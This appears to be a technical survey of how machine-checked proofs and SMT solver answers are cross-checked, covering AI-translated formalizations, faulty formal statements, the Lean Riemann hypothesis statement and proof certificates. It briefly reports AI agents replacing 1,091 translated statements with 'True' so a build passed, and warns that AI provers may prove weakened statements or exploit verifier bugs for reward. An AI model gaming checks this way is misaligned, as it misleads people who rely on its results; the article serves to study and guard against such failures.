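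Many of the accepted statements may also have been wrong. Lean accepted 322 translated statements from a collection of competition problems, but an automatic search could prove only 174 (54%) equivalent to the correct version. The search is limited, so some of the others may be equivalent too. In 16 cases, it proved that the correct statement implies the AI's but could not prove the reverse, which suggests the AI had weakened the theorem.

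Models do much better when they can see error messages and try again. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues used this method to translate 478 of 488 competition problems into Rocq. Experts checked 150 of the translations and found three errors. At that rate, about ten of the 478 would be wrong, even though Rocq accepted them all as well-formed. In *Babel-formal*, Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau tested an approach closer to mechanical translation, in which the model reads the expanded proof and writes a new script for the other system.

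The largest example is a port of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave like the source code. The first version took about three person-years to verify in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents directed by one expert moved a recent version to Lean in about six weeks. The agents proved all 4,908 required results and used 83.5 billion tokens, about 93% of which were text that the models had already processed and could reuse with less computation. The Lean version has 392,000 lines, compared with 149,000 in Rocq. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

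Most of the effort went into getting the statements right. Before most of the proof work began, other agents compared the Lean definitions and statements with the Rocq originals. They found 1,091 statements that the translating agents had replaced with `True`, which is trivial to prove. The project had still built without errors, partly because the main file did not import any of the translated modules. Review and repair used about 59% of all tokens, more than twice as many as the main proving stage.

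One subtler mismatch involved NaN, the special value computers store as the result of an invalid calculation such as 0/0. NaN can have many different bit patterns. Lean's logical model of floating-point numbers treats them all as the same value, but CompCert distinguishes them because a program can read the bits from memory. The agents therefore built a new representation that keeps the bits.

The review missed one mistake, which surfaced only when an agent tried to prove the theorem. The translation had dropped two assumptions about a number format, which made the statement false, and the agents found a counterexample that Lean's kernel confirmed. A proof attempt would not have exposed a faulty statement that was still true, just as it would not have exposed the 1,091 trivial ones.

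Wang and colleagues also compared the two compilers, which produced identical intermediate code at nine stages for 18,807 programs. This is strong evidence that the agents translated those parts of the compiler correctly, but it cannot show that the correctness theorem means the same in both systems. Confidence in that still depends on the review, in which 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result in the last round. No one has yet proved the Lean and Rocq versions equivalent.

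Theorem's *lf-lean* closes this gap for a smaller project. The company's software reads a Rocq development and generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. AI models then have to produce the translation and a proof of that theorem. They succeeded on their own for 97% of the 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on program verification.

Jason Gross, one of the developers, explained in January 2026 that the software imports the Lean version back into Rocq, where the models prove that it matches the original. Each type must correspond to its counterpart, and each function must turn corresponding inputs into corresponding outputs. If a statement were replaced with `True`, the check would normally fail, because the models would have to prove that the original statement is equivalent to `True`, which for a theorem means proving the original. The method removes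 the need for people or other AI agents to compare the statements by eye, although a textbook is much simpler than CompCert.

### What a different foundation adds

Moving a proof to a different foundation protects against a flaw in the original logic only if the new logic does not share the flaw. Lean's logic and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals are equiconsistent (both are consistent or neither is), so translating a Lean proof into that set theory would not protect against an inconsistency in Lean's logic.

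Two equiconsistent systems can prove different theorems. Bresolin and Mamino compare ZFC with a theory that adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem so is the second theory, but it proves something false. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore needs a stronger reason than equiconsistency to believe Lean's theorems. Bresolin and Mamino's result on second-order arithmetic provides one for statements such as the twin prime conjecture, but not for statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, because second-order arithmetic cannot express them.

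Bresolin and Mamino also had to specify what "natural number" means in each system. Inside Lean, one can construct a model of set theory in which the statement "ZFC is inconsistent" holds, because the model's "natural numbers" include some that are not really finite. One could conclude little about ordinary arithmetic from a theorem about those numbers. Bresolin and Mamino therefore match Lean's standard natural numbers with the standard ones in set theory. They have checked in Lean that every arithmetic theorem of the set theory is also a theorem of Lean. The converse, which matters more to people who want to rely on Lean, depends on Carneiro's set-theoretic model. In 2025, Carneiro noted that nobody had formalized the proof behind that model, but con-leche's correctness theorem has since provided a machine-checked model for every project that con-leche accepts.

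HOL Light's logic is much weaker than Lean's, and ordinary set theory can prove it consistent without any inaccessible cardinals. A theorem proved again in HOL Light would therefore still hold even if inaccessible cardinals turned out to be contradictory. Translating a proof from Lean to HOL Light is difficult because HOL Light has no universes and no types that depend on values, and Blanqui and Gontard call removing them from a proof an open problem in general. The translation that works well, from HOL Light to Rocq, goes from a weaker logic to a stronger one. It can catch a bug in HOL Light's kernel, but a contradiction in HOL Light's logic would carry over to Rocq.

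Contradictions in logics are also much rarer than bugs in programs. Bertrand Russell found one in Gottlob Frege's logic in 1901, and Jean-Yves Girard found one in an early type theory by Per Martin-Löf in 1972. The axioms that clashed with old versions of Rocq are a more recent case. People mostly found these problems while the logic was new or when they added axioms to it. By contrast, people found more than a dozen soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean in 2026 alone. Carneiro blames Rocq's history of such bugs on the many features that interact in its kernel.

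For a Lean proof, another Lean kernel therefore covers most of the known risk and usually takes minutes. Moving the proof to another foundation can take days of computing or weeks of work, and for the largest proofs it is not yet possible. Another proof assistant is more useful for comparing definitions, which does not require moving the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, only the definitions in the challenge file would matter, and that file is far smaller than the proof. Isabelle's library has its own definition of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. If someone brought both definitions into one system and proved them equivalent, a mistake in Lean's definition would go unnoticed only if Isabelle's had a matching mistake.

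## Whether the formal statement says what was intended

Every check described so far takes a formal statement as given. A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement, and Comparator can confirm that the statement matches a challenge file, but neither can check whether the statement is what people meant to prove. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the possible gap between the formal statement and the intended one "specification risk" and leave it to people to manage.

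### A valid proof that proves too little

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Somebody might formalize and prove it in Lean like this:

```
import Mathlib

def gap (p q : ℕ) : ℕ := p - q

theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, n < p ∧ p < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ gap p q ≤ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, pp⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)
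  obtain ⟨q, hq, pq⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (p + 1)
  exact ⟨p, q, hp, hq, pp, pq, by unfold gap; omega⟩
```

The theorem in effect states only that there are two primes above every *n*, although it seems to state that those primes are at most 2 apart. `gap` subtracts the larger prime from the smaller one, and Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 11 − 13 is 0, as is the gap between any other *p* and *q* with *p* < *q*. The proof picks a prime above *n* and then another above that one, which requires only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

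As with the faulty `enc`, every kernel would correctly accept this proof, and a mechanical translation into another proof assistant would keep the same definition. Comparator would help only if the challenge file had the right definition, and whoever made the mistake may have written that file too.

A formal statement that is too strong is often false and so has no proof, but one that is too weak is usually easier to prove than the intended theorem. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors of this sort can allow a claim to be proved "on a technicality", particularly if an AI also wrote the statement. A three-line proof of the twin prime conjecture would look suspicious, but if the mistake left a theorem that was still difficult, and the AI needed a million lines to prove it, the proof's length would not reveal the mistake.

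### Buzzard's questions and OpenAI's papers

Buzzard asks four questions about a proof that "is checked in Lean", and the first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Programs can answer the other three, which are about compiling, proving that exact statement and kernel bugs, but those answers are of little use if the formal statement is wrong.

In his post on Xena, Buzzard applies the first question to OpenAI's 722 papers from October 2026. He counts 290 theorems that come with code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers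 this result impressive, but it is not the conjecture.

The 13% covers only theorems that are missing altogether, not statements that look right but have a subtle fault, which people can find only by reading. A sign error also led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code, so a formal proof of the right statement would have been useful.

A Lean expert can usually read a statement quickly if all its definitions are in Mathlib, which experts have reviewed. Statements about newer or more specialized mathematics can take far longer. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and lemmas outside Mathlib.

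Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every finite group of a certain basic kind, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of this theorem. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

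He thinks the proof from Axiom's system is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense for a complete list, because if one definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing and the theorem would normally be false. But a definition broad enough to cover many other groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. People checking such a list should therefore look hardest for definitions that include too much.

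### Writing the statement twice

A second author who formalized the twin prime conjecture without seeing `gap` might require *q* = *p* + 2. Somebody could then try to prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. The second statement easily implies the first. Proving the converse would require proving the twin prime conjecture itself, because the first statement is only Euclid's theorem. Failure to prove the converse would suggest that the first statement is too weak, although a failed attempt can also mean that the proof is difficult.

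Checking whether two formalizations are equivalent catches errors better than asking two reviewers whether a statement looks right. Two reviewers can approve a statement for different bad reasons, but two faulty formalizations pass an equivalence check only if their errors give them the same meaning, which unrelated errors will rarely do.

Someone who has already proved one version, A, needs to show only that A implies the other version, B, rather than that the two are equivalent. Both versions are then proved, so the theorem holds whichever one was intended. A second statement is worth writing even after the proof is finished, because adapting a proof to a slightly different statement is usually much easier than finding the original proof.

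Computers can automate only part of this check. According to *ProofBridge* (2025), directly measuring how well a Lean theorem matches a theorem in ordinary language is an unsolved problem, but comparing two Lean theorems is tractable. Researchers who develop AI translators therefore compare the AI's Lean statement with a human-written reference, which requires a definition of "equivalent".

*SemantEq* (2026) explains why two obvious definitions of equivalence between formal statements don't work. The first counts two statements as equivalent if Lean can match them by expanding their definitions and calculating. This is too strict. It can match 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2, because calculation turns one into the other, but it treats *x* + *y* = *z* as a different statement if a second author writes the sum in the opposite order. The second accepts any proof that the statements are equivalent. This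 is too loose, because any two proved theorems imply each other. Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2 would count as equivalent, for example, even though each can be proved without the other.

A method called BEq tests whether A implies B by adding A to a Lean file, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and running a restricted search for a proof of B. It then looks for A's name in the proof, as a sign that the proof used A. A later version, BEq+, looks for the name only in its first attempt and inserts it automatically in the others. *SemantEq* reports that both methods accept some pairs that a benchmark labels as different, for example because a tactic proved B from the library alone. Its own method inspects the expanded proof that the kernel checks.

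*AIProver* (2026) describes a related weakness in BEq+. If the reference theorem is easy, BEq+ can prove it without using the statement being checked, so it accepts a special case of the theorem as equivalent. *AIProver* also records the two directions of implication separately and gives half marks to a statement that is provably weaker or stronger than the reference. This is useful for training an AI, but a finished proof would need to be of a statement at least as strong as the reference.

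Agreement between two automatic checks is not very informative either. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) compares BEq+ with a program that relies on expanding definitions. The two gave the same verdict on 90.9% of 19,072 declarations and disagreed on about 1,700. Counting a statement as correct if either check accepted it raised the average pass rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so BEq+ apparently rejected the statement in most of these disagreements. A restricted search can easily miss a proof that exists.

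### How often formal statements are wrong

Measured error rates vary widely with the difficulty of the mathematics and with how researchers count errors. When an AI translated competition problems into Rocq with the help of error messages, experts found errors in only 2% of the translations. In the test by Wu and colleagues, a version of BEq confirmed only 54% of the translated statements that Lean had accepted. This version tries a fixed sequence of tactics, while the original uses suggestions from a language model. The fixed sequence makes the results repeatable but may miss more equivalences, so the true error rate is below 46%.

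Reference statements contain errors as well. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that 16 of the 488 competition problems in a standard collection (3.3%) are unprovable as written, because of faults such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. Failure on these problems is therefore not evidence of a weak prover. The collection also contains statements that are simpler than the original problems, which raises provers' scores.

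*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) gives the example of a textbook exercise to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* is never a whole number. In the reference formalization, the sum is *n*/(*n* + 2), probably because somebody typed *n* instead of the summation index. This is between 0 and 1 for every positive *n*, so there is almost nothing left to prove. An AI that formalized the exercise correctly would fail a comparison with this reference.

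*FormalRx* (2026) asks a model to sort errors in formal statements into 29 types, including missing premises, confused quantifiers and "truncation", which seems to be the fault in `gap`. Definitions have received less attention than theorems. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier work on faithfulness mostly used school and undergraduate problems and did not measure whether definitions were right, so its developers labelled 200 AI-written graduate-level statements and definitions for faithfulness.

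### Reading back, small cases and known consequences

Another way to check a formal statement is to have a person or an AI translate it back into ordinary language without seeing the original claim, then compare the translation with that claim. This can expose a missing condition or a theorem that covers only a special case. It is less reliable for catching a faulty definition, because the translator may guess the meaning from the name. A translator who sees `gap p q ≤ 2` will probably write "at most 2 apart" without looking up `gap`. Replacing the name with a meaningless one such as `f` would force the translator to read the definition.

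Evaluating `gap 11 13` in Lean would have revealed this fault in seconds, because the result is 0 when it should be 2. Testing small cases is especially useful at the edges of a definition, where conventions about zero, empty sets and undefined values cause trouble. It is less useful for objects that nobody can calculate with directly, such as an infinite group.

For those objects, people can derive properties that the right definition should satisfy. A definition that fails any of them is wrong, but one that satisfies several may still be wrong unless mathematicians know that only one object has all those properties, as with the complete ordered field that Blanqui and Gontard used for the real numbers.

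### What the Riemann statement means

The Riemann zeta function, ζ, is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers *s* whose real part is above 1, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Sutherland quotes, is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The negative even numbers are known zeros, which mathematicians call trivial.

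David Loeffler and Michael Stoll developed this part of Mathlib and published their account of it in 2025, well before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have shaped the definition to make the proof easier. The Lean and Mathlib communities also say that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition carefully.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes an earlier case in which experts found a problem by reading a formal statement. Loeffler's first version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude *s* = 1. Mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if this value happened to be 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the actual hypothesis.

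The value of ζ(1) was an unplanned result of an earlier step in the construction, which subtracts 1/(1 − *s*), and of Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0. Loeffler and Stoll needed a long calculation to show that it equals (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, so the first version had been right by luck. They warned that an AI system might exploit such an oversight, leading mathematicians to believe that it had settled a conjecture when it had settled a much easier statement.

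Translating the statement back into words would not have revealed this problem. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a page that maps the code in Alpöge's release, paraphrases the statement as most mathematicians would, without mentioning *s* = 1. That paraphrase fits Loeffler's first version and the corrected one equally well.

The definition of ζ also needs checking. Loeffler and Stoll build it from an integral rather than the familiar sum, so a reader could easily overlook a mistake. But only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 is holomorphic (complex-differentiable) and equals the sum wherever the real part of *s* is above 1. Mathlib contains proofs that its function has both properties. Readers can therefore confirm the definition everywhere except at 1 without following the construction.

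Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich wrote a second Lean formalization of the hypothesis in 2020, using a different function, η(*s*) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which equals (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(*s*). The extra factor has zeros with real part 1, so a statement about η has to exclude those, but it doesn't need to handle an undefined value. Their version would make a good independent comparison, but Loeffler and Stoll had not tried to prove the two versions equivalent when they wrote their paper.

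### How Robin's inequality tests it

Volunteers tested the statement in another way when they combined Alpöge's theorem with earlier Lean code to prove Robin's inequality. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. As Luca and Solé (2025) state it, the inequality is

σ(*n*) < e^γ *n* log log *n* for every *n* above 5,040.

Guy Robin proved that this is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is.

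The volunteers' final theorem is an inequality about divisors and logarithms, and its statement does not mention ζ. If a kernel correctly accepts its proof, the inequality holds even if Mathlib's definition of ζ is wrong. Robin's published theorem then implies the Riemann hypothesis in its ordinary meaning. If Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis had covered only some of the zeros, the volunteers probably could not have derived the inequality from it.

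Anyone can also try the inequality on small numbers, whereas no comparably simple calculation tests the definition of ζ. For *n* = 5,040, σ(*n*) is 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237, so the inequality fails, which is why the statement has to be limited to *n* above 5,040. For *n* = 10,080, σ(*n*) is 39,312 and the right-hand side is roughly 39,900, so the inequality holds.

This route still depends on Robin's own proof, which people have checked in the ordinary way, and on somebody reading the Lean version of the inequality. Both are much easier to trust than an unread proof of 17 million lines.

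Morrison, in *Lagarias criterion is equivalent to RH*, set a similar test as a Lean problem, which nobody had solved by May 2026. It asks for a proof that Mathlib's statement is equivalent to

σ(*n*) ≤ H_*n* + exp(H_*n*) log(H_*n*) for every positive *n*,

where H_*n* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 1 both sides equal 1, so anyone who typed < for ≤ would have a false inequality. Alpöge's proof has since made half of the problem trivial, because a theorem that is already proved follows from anything. The other half, deriving the inequality, would still be a useful test.

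### The statements that came with the proof

Alpöge's release also includes theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like ζ but with each term multiplied by a coefficient from a repeating pattern called a Dirichlet character. The release uses Mathlib's definition of these functions but its own formal statements of the theorems. People outside the project had years to find faults in Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but not in these statements, which appeared together with the proof.

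Fortunately, the statements are short, and Artificial Wasteland prints all of them in 19 lines. It removes or changes their conditions one at a time and proves in Lean what happens. Engineers test software in a similar way, by making deliberate changes and seeing which ones have an effect. The table lists some of the paper's changes, and its third row adds another whose effect follows from a theorem already in Mathlib.

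| Statement | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Mathlib) | Stop excluding −2, −4, −6, … | False, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| Riemann hypothesis (Mathlib) | Stop excluding *s* = 1 | Equivalent, because Lean's ζ(1) is not 0 |
| No L-function is zero where the real part is above 1/2 | Replace 1/2 with 1 | True, but Mathlib already proves it |
| Zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1 lie on the line 1/2 | Also include real part 0 | False, because some L-functions have zeros there |
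| The same, for "primitive" characters only | Also include real part 0 | False, because some have a zero at *s* = 0 |

The zeros in the fourth row come from characters such as the one that is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even numbers. Its L-function is (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(*s*), and the first factor is 0 at *s* = 0 and at regular intervals of about 9.06 in both directions along the line with real part 0. The L-functions of primitive characters, which do not come from a shorter repeating pattern, lack most of these zeros.

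Three of the five changes make the statement false, so no valid proof of the changed version could exist. The third change, which replaces 1/2 with 1, is the dangerous one because the result would be true but already known. It would still look like a deep theorem about L-functions, and every checker would accept it. Only a reader who knew the number should be 1/2 would notice the error.

Comparing the statements also gives a little evidence that they are correct. The simplest Dirichlet character is always 1, and its L-function is ζ, so the statement about zeros with real part between 0 and 1 covers ζ's zeros there. Together with facts already in Mathlib, it implies Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis. This rules out some mistakes, but a statement that covered only that one character would also imply Mathlib's version.

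Number theorists have read these lines since the release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a page that reproduces the five theorems as written in Lean and explains why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. The name could also confuse readers, because some mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much larger families of functions. Sutherland specifies that here it refers only to Dirichlet L-functions.

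### When the same model writes both statements

An AI can write a second formalization in minutes, but if the same model wrote the first, it may misread the claim in the same way. In *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts classified the errors in 100 AI-written statements. Three of their six categories cover misunderstandings of the original problem, and the other three cover mistakes in expressing it in Lean. A model probably won't type the same wrong bracket in the same place twice, but it is much more likely to repeat a misunderstanding of a word. The two statements will then agree even though both are wrong.

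Suppose a model gets one statement in 20 wrong, and a second attempt repeats half of these mistakes. One statement in 40 would then be wrong even though the two attempts were proved equivalent. Further attempts by the same model would help little if the remaining mistakes came from a fixed misunderstanding.

Using a model from another company should help, but many models learn from the same textbooks, benchmarks and Mathlib. If a textbook's first chapter specifies that all rings are commutative, two models given only a later exercise may both leave out that condition. They may also have learned from the same faulty reference statements. An AI that translates a formal statement back into words, or judges whether two statements match, can share these misunderstandings.

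Isolation is the easiest thing to improve. The second model should receive the informal claim and its context but not the first formalization, because a model given `gap` may reuse it. It is also better to write the second statement before anyone looks for a proof, as happened with Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis. For an important theorem, a person who knows the subject should write at least one of the statements, or read the statement and every definition outside Mathlib that it uses. The reading would take minutes for the 19 lines in Alpöge's release and much longer for the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups.

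## Solvers: a second solver or a checkable certificate

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a formula true, as a SAT solver does, but the formula can also contain whole numbers, strings, sets and other kinds of data. The rules for each kind of data make up a theory. Z3 and cvc5 are two of the most widely used SMT solvers.

As with the one-bit cipher, anyone can check the answer "satisfiable" by plugging in the solver's values, but checking "unsatisfiable", which means that no values satisfy the formula, takes a second solver or a certificate. "Unsatisfiable" is usually the answer people want to rely on. Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, in effect uses Z3 to search for ways a function could break its specification, and it accepts the function if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. A wrong "unsatisfiable" could therefore let a faulty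 program through, while a wrong "satisfiable" would cause a false rejection. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that an AI agent rewarded for passing the verifier has a strong incentive to find errors that let faulty programs through.

### Comparing two solvers

*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes a year-long comparison of Z3 with CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The researchers' tool swapped an operator in existing formulas for another of the same type, such as > for =, and ran both solvers on the result. Developers confirmed 819 bugs, including 184 soundness bugs (157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4), in which a solver called a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable or the reverse. Before this kind of testing began, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 in over three years, and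 fewer than 50 in CVC4 in over eight.

One of the formulas required that 2*a*/*a* and *a*/*a* both equal 1. No nonzero *a* works, since 2*a*/*a* would be 2. But the standard language for SMT formulas lets 0/0 have any value, so *a* = 0 is a solution if 0/0 is 1. Z3 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable".

Later testing found far fewer wrong answers. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to write programs that generate formulas, then ran about ten million of those formulas on Z3 and cvc5. Of the 45 bugs it reported, 35 were crashes, six were invalid solutions and four were soundness bugs. The solvers may have improved, although the two teams used different tools and starting formulas. Wrong answers still occur. In November 2026, Philipp reported that Z3, with its default settings, returned "unsatisfiable" for a simple satisfiable formula about a set of four numbers.

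A second solver would have exposed most of these soundness bugs, because the testers found them through disagreements between solvers. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how often solvers share a bug, since a comparison misses cases where both give the same wrong answer. Philipp found one shared bug in Boolector and Bitwuzla. SMT formulas can define several temporary names at once, and the standard does not let these definitions refer to each other. Both solvers allowed such references, so both answered "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution. Bitwuzla is Boolector's successor, which makes the pair a poor choice for cross-checking. Testers can find shared bugs by building formulas whose answers they already know. According to Winterer and colleagues, a tool called YinYang had found 30 soundness bugs in Z3 and CVC4 in this way.

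Sometimes there is hardly any other solver to compare. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug in code for finite fields, which here means arithmetic modulo a very large prime. Developers of zero-knowledge programs, which let people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, use this arithmetic heavily. The formula was

2*w*₀ + *w*₁ = 4,

which has the solution *w*₀ = 2, *w*₁ = 0. Cvc5 treated the left-hand side as a two-bit number. Two bits can represent at most 3, so cvc5 answered "unsatisfiable". But nothing in the formula required *w*₀ and *w*₁ to be bits. The code compared the total with the maximum before checking this condition, and TBTL fixed the bug by moving six lines.

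TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier for zero-knowledge programs. The bug could have caused the verifier to declare a faulty program safe. Cvc5 was one of the first general-purpose SMT solvers to support finite fields directly, so users had few alternatives. They could have tried cvc5's older finite-field method, which would probably have given the right answer, although it shares much of cvc5's other code. Sun and colleagues had found another fault in how cvc5 handles the same kind of sum, but that fault produced wrong solutions, which anyone could detect by substituting them into the original problem.

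### A certificate for "unsatisfiable"

A certificate for "unsatisfiable" is a list of small deductions that ends in a contradiction. SAT solvers work with clauses, each of which lists several conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. Philipp gives this example of four clauses that cannot all be true:

```
1:  x or y
2:  x or not y
3:  not x or y
4:  not x or not y
```

The proof has two steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x". To check it, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which violates clause 2, so x must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Step 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and this violates clause 4. In LRAT, a common format for such proofs, with x written as 1, the certificate is:

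```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line gives the step number, the new clause, a zero, the hints, and another zero. The hints list the earlier clauses to use, in order. In the older DRAT format, the lines would be just `1 0` and `0`, and the checker would have to search for the right clauses. An LRAT checker needs no search, so it can be simple enough for people to prove correct. The hints don't have to be trusted, because a correct checker rejects a step if its hints don't lead to a contradiction.

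Both formats also allow a step that does not follow from the earlier clauses, as long as it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose a problem asks for a way to divide numbers into two groups. The groups are interchangeable, so the solver can put one number in the first group without losing any essentially different solution. This halves the search, and the solver can justify the step in the certificate.

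If a correct checker accepts the certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable, even if the solver has bugs. Agreement between two solvers does not guarantee this. According to *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024), the organizers of the annual SAT competition have required certificates for "unsatisfiable" answers since 2013 because such answers were generally unreliable without them.

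### A 200-terabyte proof

Certificates can be enormous. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, found that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, while showing that no division works for the first 7,825 took almost 200 terabytes of DRAT proofs.

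They split the problem into a million parts and solved it in about two days on 800 processor cores. They also proved that the parts cover every case, because a missing part could have contained a solution. The proofs took 14 terabytes even when compressed, so they published 68 gigabytes of instructions that anyone can use to recreate the proofs. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check with a formally verified checker, which needed a more detailed, 389-terabyte version of the proofs.

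| Task | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Splitting the problem and solving the parts | 35,000 hours |
| Recreating the proofs from the published instructions | 13,000 hours |
| Checking them with an ordinary checker | 16,000 hours |
| Converting recreated proofs to the more detailed format | 21,000 hours |
| Checking those with the verified checker | 63,000 hours |

For a typical part, producing the proof took 48 seconds and checking it took 61, not counting the time spent splitting the problem into parts. The certificate records what the solver derived from its dead ends, so the checker has to repeat much of the work. Checking a proof therefore doesn't always take much less computation than finding it, though the checker can still be a far simpler program than the solver.

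Verified checkers have become much faster. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) reports that an LRAT checker, proved correct in the proof assistant ACL2, checked a proof with 68,667 clauses in under nine seconds, almost as fast as an unverified checker. A later checker, cake_lpr, is verified down to its machine code using the CakeML compiler, which is also used for the proof assistant Candle. In Philipp's tests, a new checker that AI agents wrote in Rust and verified with Verus was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, but users of the new checker have to trust the Rust compiler.

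The extra assurance is worthwhile, because Philipp found that three unverified checkers accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable, while the verified checkers accepted none of them. The program lrat-check accepted an empty clause with no hints. Another widely used checker, drat-trim, treated a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it read −010 as −8 instead of −10, which produced a contradiction that was not in the formula.

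### Why SMT certificates are harder

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver, and the certificate for that part can look much like LRAT. But the certificate also has to justify the facts the solver uses from its theories, for example that *x* cannot be both above and below 0. It also has to justify what the solver does before it starts searching, when it rewrites the formula, introduces new symbols and picks particular cases of statements that begin "for all".

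The number of rules is a good indication of the difficulty. Cvc5's proof format, CPC, has more than 662 rules, compared with only a few kinds of step in LRAT. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sends a Lean problem to cvc5, rebuilds the resulting proof in Lean and has Lean's kernel check it. The tool supports about 200 of the rules and leaves any step it cannot rebuild for the user to prove. It must also handle differences between the two logics. SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one element, but a Lean type can be empty, so Lean-SMT rejects a step that depends on this assumption unless Lean can confirm it.

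Mohamed and colleagues found that Lean-SMT checks SMT proofs more slowly than unverified checkers do, though generally by less than a factor of ten. Its advantage is a smaller trusted base.

Another format, Alethe, supports fewer theories than CPC. According to *PICID* (2025), programs can rebuild Alethe proofs in Isabelle and some of these proofs in Rocq, but the usual standalone checker, Carcara, is not formally verified. Producing proofs also slows solvers and may require users to turn off some optimizations. *Sundance* (2026), which introduces a new SMT solver, notes that program verifiers do not check solver proofs.

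Philipp's project is an exception. AI agents modified Z3 to write certificates and built two verified checkers for them, one in Isabelle and one in Rust. If Z3 cannot yet justify a step, the certificate marks it as a hole, and the checkers reject any certificate with a hole. Together with a separate tool for formulas about bits, the checkers confirmed all 3,726 "unsatisfiable" answers that Verus needed for 20 pieces of software. This took around 22 minutes, about as long as running Verus itself. However, the 20 pieces were the project's own examples and checkers, and the certificate format covers only what Verus needs.

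Anthropic models wrote both checkers, and Philipp acknowledges that models from the same company do not make independent mistakes. This is less worrying for the checkers' logic, because separate tools checked the two proofs of correctness. But some of the code that reads the input files has no proof, so the same misunderstanding could affect both checkers there.

### The encoding

A second solver and a certificate checker both start from a formula, so neither can detect whether the formula misrepresents the original problem. In the encoding of the Pythagorean triples problem, each number has a variable that is true if the number belongs to the first group. Each triple adds two clauses, which prevent its three numbers from all being in the same group.

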